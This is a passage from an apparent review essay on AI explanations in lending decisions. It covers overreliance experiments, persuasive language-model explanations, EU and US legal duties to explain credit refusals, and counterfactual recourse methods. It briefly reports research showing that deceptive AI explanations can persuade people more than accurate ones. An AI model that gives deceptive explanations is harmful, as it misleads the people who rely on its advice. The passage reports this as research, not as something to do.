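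This is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. But a highlighted path is an unusual kind of explanation. It is closer to a proof, which people can check without knowing where it came from. The researchers drew the paths themselves, and the paths don't describe how a model works. Feature scores don't let a loan officer check a prediction this way. An officer who learns that a short credit history lowered applicant 1272's score by 0.43 can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay.

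A few other studies also found that explanations helped. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people who weren't experts looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. They did better with an explained model than with a black box, and took about 4.5 seconds per picture either way. This may be another case where the explanation was easy to check, since a person can quickly look at a suspected defect. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training on radiology reports. Their majority answers matched the experts' more often when they had explanations.

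In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) studied something closer to the highlighted path. Non-experts judged factual claims with an AI's help and could open the evidence behind its verdict. They used the evidence in every version of the experiment, regardless of whether the AI was correct or certain. When they also had a written explanation, they opened the evidence less often, but they went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. A written explanation can therefore distract people from the material they need to check the answer, which for a loan officer would be payslips and bank statements.

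### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can change when people see an explanation instead of improving the explanation itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Their analysis covers 199 people.

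Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Designs like these, which interrupt quick judgments, are called *cognitive forcing functions*. The table shows average results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
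|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance substantially, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they chose correctly on those meals about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with about 72% with immediate explanations. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if following wrong advice did more harm than ignoring right advice.

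The AI's mistakes were visible in its explanations, which listed the ingredients it had recognised. When it was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Most people with immediate explanations followed the AI anyway. An item missing from a list may be harder to notice than a path that goes through a wall.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when it was wrong. A company that picked the design its staff preferred would therefore tend to get more overreliance. On the complete task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong.

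Every version with an AI included explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped. Forcing people to think might have worked just as well with only the AI's suggestion.

### What the reviews found

The best-known attempt to combine the results is a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that it covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that explanations worked better with text than with tables. According to Marusich and colleagues, its main result was that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than predictions alone do. Because the 44 studies came from only nine papers, many of them probably shared participants, tasks or software, so they provide less evidence than 44 independent studies would.

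The difference between text and tables is bad news for lenders, whose data are mostly tables. Highlighted words may be easier to check than feature scores because people can read a phrase and judge what it means.

Raees and Papangelis' review is more recent but doesn't calculate an average effect. Of the 22 studies, they count seven in which changes to the system improved appropriate reliance, five in which changes made it worse, and six that found no clear effect. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the helpful methods, but they list explanations based on features or similar examples as having no effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also describes the evidence on explanations and overreliance as mixed.

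### Language models that argue for their advice

Most of these studies used highlighted words, weights or short notes as explanations, but language models can now argue fluently for any recommendation. In May 2026, Marusich and colleagues reported an experiment on whether such arguments help. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

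The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance on the model did, though not as expected. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The increase with persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone.

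A further, unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only predictions were better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The made-up loan officer table shows the same pattern. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the timer didn't start until the full explanation was on screen.

All of these explanations supported the answer the model had given. An explanation written to deceive could do more damage. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones.

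*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. The advice came alone, with written reasons, with highlighted phrases, or with both.

| | Tutors | Others |
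|---|---|---|
| Correct with no AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with advice alone | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Correct with advice and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Wrong when the advice was wrong: no AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong when the advice was wrong: advice alone | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the advice was wrong: written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Written reasons increased overreliance and made tutors less likely to reject right advice, but had no significant effect on accuracy. They also took time to read, so tutors spent 10.3 seconds on each case instead of 5.9. Highlighted phrases took about as long and didn't change overreliance.

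People got about half of these cases wrong without any advice (the "no AI" figures), so many of the errors that look like overreliance would have happened anyway. This is why a first answer matters. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice per version, so the figures for any one person are very rough.

### Whether people read the explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, first studied trust, then turned to whether people read explanations at all. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would drop out, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, and others saw feature scores as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people.

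In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw it, 87% didn't follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the advice before giving their final answer.

The people who missed the hidden instruction weren't necessarily careless. It was in the easiest case, where everyone had already given the same answer as the AI. Across the study, people spent only about half as long on advice that agreed with their first answer. This was a reasonable way to save effort, since quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones and people's accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, close to the AI's own 73%.

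But it leaves a gap in human oversight. If an officer and a model make the same mistake, perhaps because both treat the same neighbourhood as risky, the officer has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal it.

### Poor explanations, artificial tasks and untrained users

Defenders of explanations can reply that the explanations in these experiments were poor. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. The systems that best helped people understand a model were interactive and adapted to their users, but there were few of them.

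Two experiments count against this reply. Bansal and colleagues used arguments and phrases chosen by people, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's actual weights, a perfectly faithful explanation, and this made large errors harder to catch. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results support a narrower version of the reply, that most explanations are poor at helping people check answers. In their study, showing a path on the maze helped people, but giving them the same path to read didn't.

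Another reply is that the tasks were artificial. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, and almost half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Spillner and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca and others that results from stand-in tasks didn't predict results from real decisions.

This objection is fair, but it applies at least as much to the encouraging results, some of which come from maze experiments. Marusich and colleagues used real records of students and incomes, and explanations still didn't help. The effect of the 50-cent bonus does suggest that people check more carefully when more is at stake. A loan officer's mistakes cost much more than 50 cents, though the applicant or the bank may bear that cost instead of the officer.

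The remaining reply is that the participants were untrained. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used novices. Chen and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of this. The tutors did slightly worse with AI than the other participants because they often rejected correct advice. But without AI they did no better than the others, so their training may not have helped with this task. The research on data scientists also counts against the reply. So does a study of medical treatment choices that Buçinca and colleagues cite, in which explanations didn't help people detect wrong recommendations.

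Training people to use a particular model differs from professional training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes sessions before a task that help people learn what an AI is like. Several of these experiments included a little training of this kind. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people ten practice apartments with the real prices, and Vasconcelos and colleagues let people practise on mazes and told them whether they were right. But many of the experiments lasted less than half an hour. A loan officer who used one model for a year, and found out which borrowers repaid, might learn which of its explanations to doubt. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies have followed how people's reliance develops over time.

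## Whether people subject to a decision get reasons they can check and act on

A loan officer who doubts a model's advice can reject it, but the applicant usually hears only about the refusal, and can then dispute it or change something and apply again. An applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment needs to know which facts the lender used. If the file is accurate, the applicant needs to know what would be enough for approval next time. The law in Europe and the United States deals mostly with disclosing the facts used, while much of the technical research deals with identifying what would change the decision.

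### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions apply when, for instance, a contract makes the automation necessary or the person has consented, but in both cases the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation.

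The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

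The Court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". This comes close to legally requiring faithfulness, because a convincing account of some other procedure isn't enough. The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed description of every step.

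An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended much fuller disclosure, including the formula, the value CK received on each factor, and a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The EU Court suggested a simpler option. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, though the EU Court did not call it one.

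The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. So a lender in the EU can't end a dispute just by claiming secrecy, although Hind and colleagues count secrecy as an advantage of taught reasons.

The main gap in Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a loan officer really weighs each file. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself when the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR may also change, as a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

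### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. The right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

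It is less clear whether a borrower can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a week earlier, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the rules on classification, technical requirements and the duties of companies now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a chapter that the EU didn't postpone, so it appears to have applied since August 2026.

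But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue in December 2026 that Article 86 doesn't cover its model. Until a court or regulator resolves this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

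### What a US lender must say

US law has required reasons for refused credit since long before neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific, principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes what is another faithfulness requirement, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

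The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied the standard to AI in two circulars. In the first, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders may not rely on its sample checklist of reasons when the items on it don't accurately describe their real reasons.

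The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* notes that the agency withdrew 67 documents that day because of a general policy against issuing guidance, without questioning their content. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still bind lenders. The withdrawal removed only the CFPB's explanation of how those rules apply to AI.

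*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with nearly the same content as the 2022 circular. The column may have the wrong year, so lenders shouldn't rely on it without an official copy.

Regulation B changed in 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (Goodwin Procter, 2026) lists amendments on disparate impact (policies that harm a protected group without mentioning it), special credit programmes and small-business lending. The duty to give reasons appears to be unchanged. Two organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

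The duty is also weaker than the word "accurately" suggests. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also lets lenders pick the reasons in more than one way. They can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. A made-up scorecard shows that the choice can change the main reason:

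| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 25 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 28 | 40 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 short on credit history, so the notice would list income first. Compared with all applicants, they are 18 points short on income and 20 short on credit history, so the notice would list credit history first. Either notice would be legal. Shapley values have the same problem, because they also depend on the choice of baseline.

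From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that also cover the handling of existing loans. The advocacy group Better Markets argues that a federal bank regulator's new AI framework ignores the risk that banks will refuse loans without giving clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

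### Searching for the nearest case with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to inform people without disclosing the model, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted an explanation to help someone understand a decision, contest it, and find out what would have to change. Their method looks for an altered case *x′* that gets the desired result and is as close as possible to the original case *x*:

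$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *f* is the model and *y′* is the output that the applicant wants. The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered case is from *y′*, and the second measures how far the altered case is from the original. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*.

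The distance adds up the changes to all the features:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies between people. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD makes a $1,000 change in income count for less than a change of 1,000 in a feature that hardly varies. Adding up absolute changes, rather than their squares, also favours answers that change only a few features.

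Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with a risk estimate of 68 a score of 0.40. Each extra point on the risk estimate adds 0.05, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. If the MAD is 10 points and the applicant gains *t* points, the program minimises

$$\lambda\,(0.05t-0.10)^2+\frac{t}{10}$$

The minimum is at t = 2 − 20/λ, for any λ of at least 10. With λ = 20, the program adds one point and stops at 69, which is still a refusal. With λ = 1,000, it adds 1.98 points. The score approaches 70 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the lender should round the increase up and rerun the model before telling anyone.

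The main strength of a counterfactual is that that last check is easy. But the explanation can still leave out a lot, because it doesn't cover the facts that stayed the same.

### What must be present and what must be absent

IBM's contrastive method, which produced the counterfactual for applicant 1272, comes from *Explanations based on the Missing* by Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018). They start from how doctors explain a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the doctor diagnoses flu because the patient has no chills or sputum.

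The method therefore looks for two things. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the case that would be enough, by itself, for the model to give the same answer. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that would change the answer, so it has to be absent for the answer to stand. To find a pertinent negative δ, the program minimises

$$c\,\max\bigl\{p_{\text{old}}(x+\delta)-p_{\text{new}}(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\bigr\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x+\delta-\text{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

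The first term compares the model's output for its original answer with its output for the best alternative. This term falls until the alternative leads by a margin κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress and rebuild typical cases. It rebuilds unusual cases badly, so this term steers the search away from applicants unlike anyone in the data. Wachter and colleagues' formula has no such term. The search for a pertinent positive is similar, but it keeps only part of what is already in the case.

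IBM's competition-winning credit rule refused an applicant with 25 satisfactory accounts because their risk estimate was 68 and the rule required 70. The low estimate was enough for a refusal by itself, and two more points would have changed the decision.

"Absent" is easier to define for a symptom than for a number. A risk estimate always has some value, so someone has to choose which value counts as absent, as with the baseline for Shapley values.

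### Two points that the applicant can't add

The nearest counterfactual for this applicant is a risk estimate of 70, two points higher, but applicants can't raise this estimate directly because someone else calculates it from the rest of their credit record.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) study *recourse*, a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within their control. Their program searches for changes that would alter the decision, and an analyst can first mark features as fixed or as able to move in only one direction. If the analyst marks the risk estimate as fixed, the program finds no such changes for this applicant, because both lines of the rule require an estimate of at least 70. It would then report that the applicant has no recourse.

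That would be too pessimistic, because the risk estimate depends on other things. The applicant could pay off card debt, which lowers the revolving burden and might also raise the risk estimate. But the rule doesn't show how much debt the applicant would have to pay off to raise the estimate by two points. To advise the applicant properly, a lender needs a model of how the features affect one another as well as the model that makes the decision.

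*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) gives an example in which an ordinary counterfactual explanation recommends a larger change than the person needs. A lender approves people whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. A search that treats salary and savings as independent would recommend raising the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000. But this applicant saves 30% of any extra pay, so raising the salary to $85,000 would also bring savings to $28,000, which is enough for approval. The search would therefore recommend a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 is sufficient.

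Ignoring cause and effect can also produce advice that fails. Another applicant under IBM's rule has 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 76 and a revolving burden of 70. This person can qualify by lowering the burden to 63 or by having one fewer account, since the rule allows a burden of up to 78 for people with at most 22 accounts. If the distance formula weights one account the same as seven points of burden, the two counterfactuals are equally close, and a program might report either.

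Suppose an explanation recommends having one fewer account. The applicant owes $7,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000, and closes an unused card with a limit of $2,000. The applicant now owes 87.5% of the total limit, up from 70%, and the lender refuses again.

The lender could show both options and let the applicant choose the easier or less harmful one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out how much power the choice gives whoever makes it. They also object to measuring difficulty by how much a feature varies in the training data. A seven-point change in burden may be easy for one person and impossible for another, and the data don't show for whom. A change that helps someone get a loan can also harm them in other ways, such as when they give up a course to earn more.

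Advice can also become outdated. Suppose our first applicant takes a year to raise their risk estimate from 68 to 70, and in that time the lender switches to the rule in IBM's credit tutorial, which comes from the same data. That rule refuses anyone with more than 17 satisfactory accounts and a risk estimate of 72 or below, so the applicant is refused again despite having done what the lender asked. Caraker and colleagues note that even the reason stated in an adverse-action notice can change when only the random seed used in training changes.

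A lender could reduce this problem by dating its advice and honouring it for a fixed period. It could also look for changes that would get the applicant approved under several retrained models, though the applicant would usually have to do more. The EU and US duties described here don't require either step.

### Which explanations could meet each duty

Courts have said little about particular methods, so the table is partly a matter of judgement.

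| Explanation | GDPR Article 15 | AI Act Article 86 | US adverse-action notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule that makes the decision | Yes, in plain words | Yes, with an account of how the lender used it | Yes, by naming the failed conditions |
| Counterfactual | Possibly, by the Court's own suggestion | Only in part | Only if it includes the principal reasons |
| Feature scores | Doubtful without a translation into words | Only in part | Possibly, if the method fits the question |
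| Surrogate model | Doubtful, since it describes another procedure | Doubtful | Risky, for the same reason |
| Taught reason or self-explanation | Only if the lender checks it against the model | The same | The same |

A counterfactual search limited to changes within the applicant's control will skip any feature the applicant can't change. If such a feature was the main reason for a refusal, the most helpful advice would leave out the reason that US law requires the lender to give, so the lender would have to send both.

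Feature scores suit the US notice better than the other duties because the notice is a short list of factors. But a lender has to decide what the scores should measure. A conditional Shapley value can give a high score to a fact the model never used, and a notice that listed this fact would not describe a factor "actually considered or scored".

Taught reasons can be plausible but false. A notice could cite "insufficient income", for example, even if the model decided by postcode.

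Article 86 also requires an account of the AI system's role in the decision, which none of these methods produces. They explain the model, so they can't show whether the officer read the file or approved the model's recommendation in five seconds.

### A reason to contest or a reason that makes sense

Hind and colleagues want explanations that match what a person in the field would say. On this view, a short, familiar reason serves a refused applicant well, and most applicants have no use for an account of the model. The EU Court's decision partly supports this view, since the Court ruled out formulas and asked for plain language.

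BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to detect mistakes, recognise discrimination and complain. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. People could then take what they learn to a regulator. BEUC also expects the explanation to reveal faults such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This seems unrealistic, because a company that knew about such faults would have a strong reason not to mention them.

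CK's case is a good argument for BEUC's view. "Equal weighting" is understandable and sounds fair, but it gave her nothing to dispute. The agency's answer lost credibility only because the score it sent her contradicted the refusal. With a slightly lower score, the same explanation would have been plausible, and she might not have pursued the case.

The two views conflict less if the short reason includes a fact the applicant can check. "We need £25,000 and our records show £20,000" is as easy to read as "insufficient income" and easier to contest, because it gives the applicant a specific figure.

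Even an applicant who gets a precise reason, such as low income, can't run the model to find out whether income affected the decision. They can only compare the recorded income with their payslips. Someone with access to the model has to test it, and the procedure for trade secrets in the EU judgment at least gives a regulator or court a way to get that access.

Research on what affected people want mostly asks volunteers to imagine a decision. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people made-up decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with different styles of explanation. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when people could compare several styles, but real applicants usually see only one. Some participants objected to being judged by statistics about other people, an objection that no explanation of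 the model would resolve.

In *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski gave people different amounts of information about an automated loan decision. The amount affected how adequately informed people felt, and those who felt better informed tended to find the system more trustworthy. In their comments, participants asked for consistent explanations that suggested something they could do.

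These measures capture how an explanation seems to someone with nothing at stake. They don't show whether a refused applicant would find a mistake in the file, or get the loan a year later by following the advice. Lenders could find out from their own records by comparing applicants who received different kinds of explanation and counting how many successfully disputed the decision, how many reapplied, and how many of those repaid.
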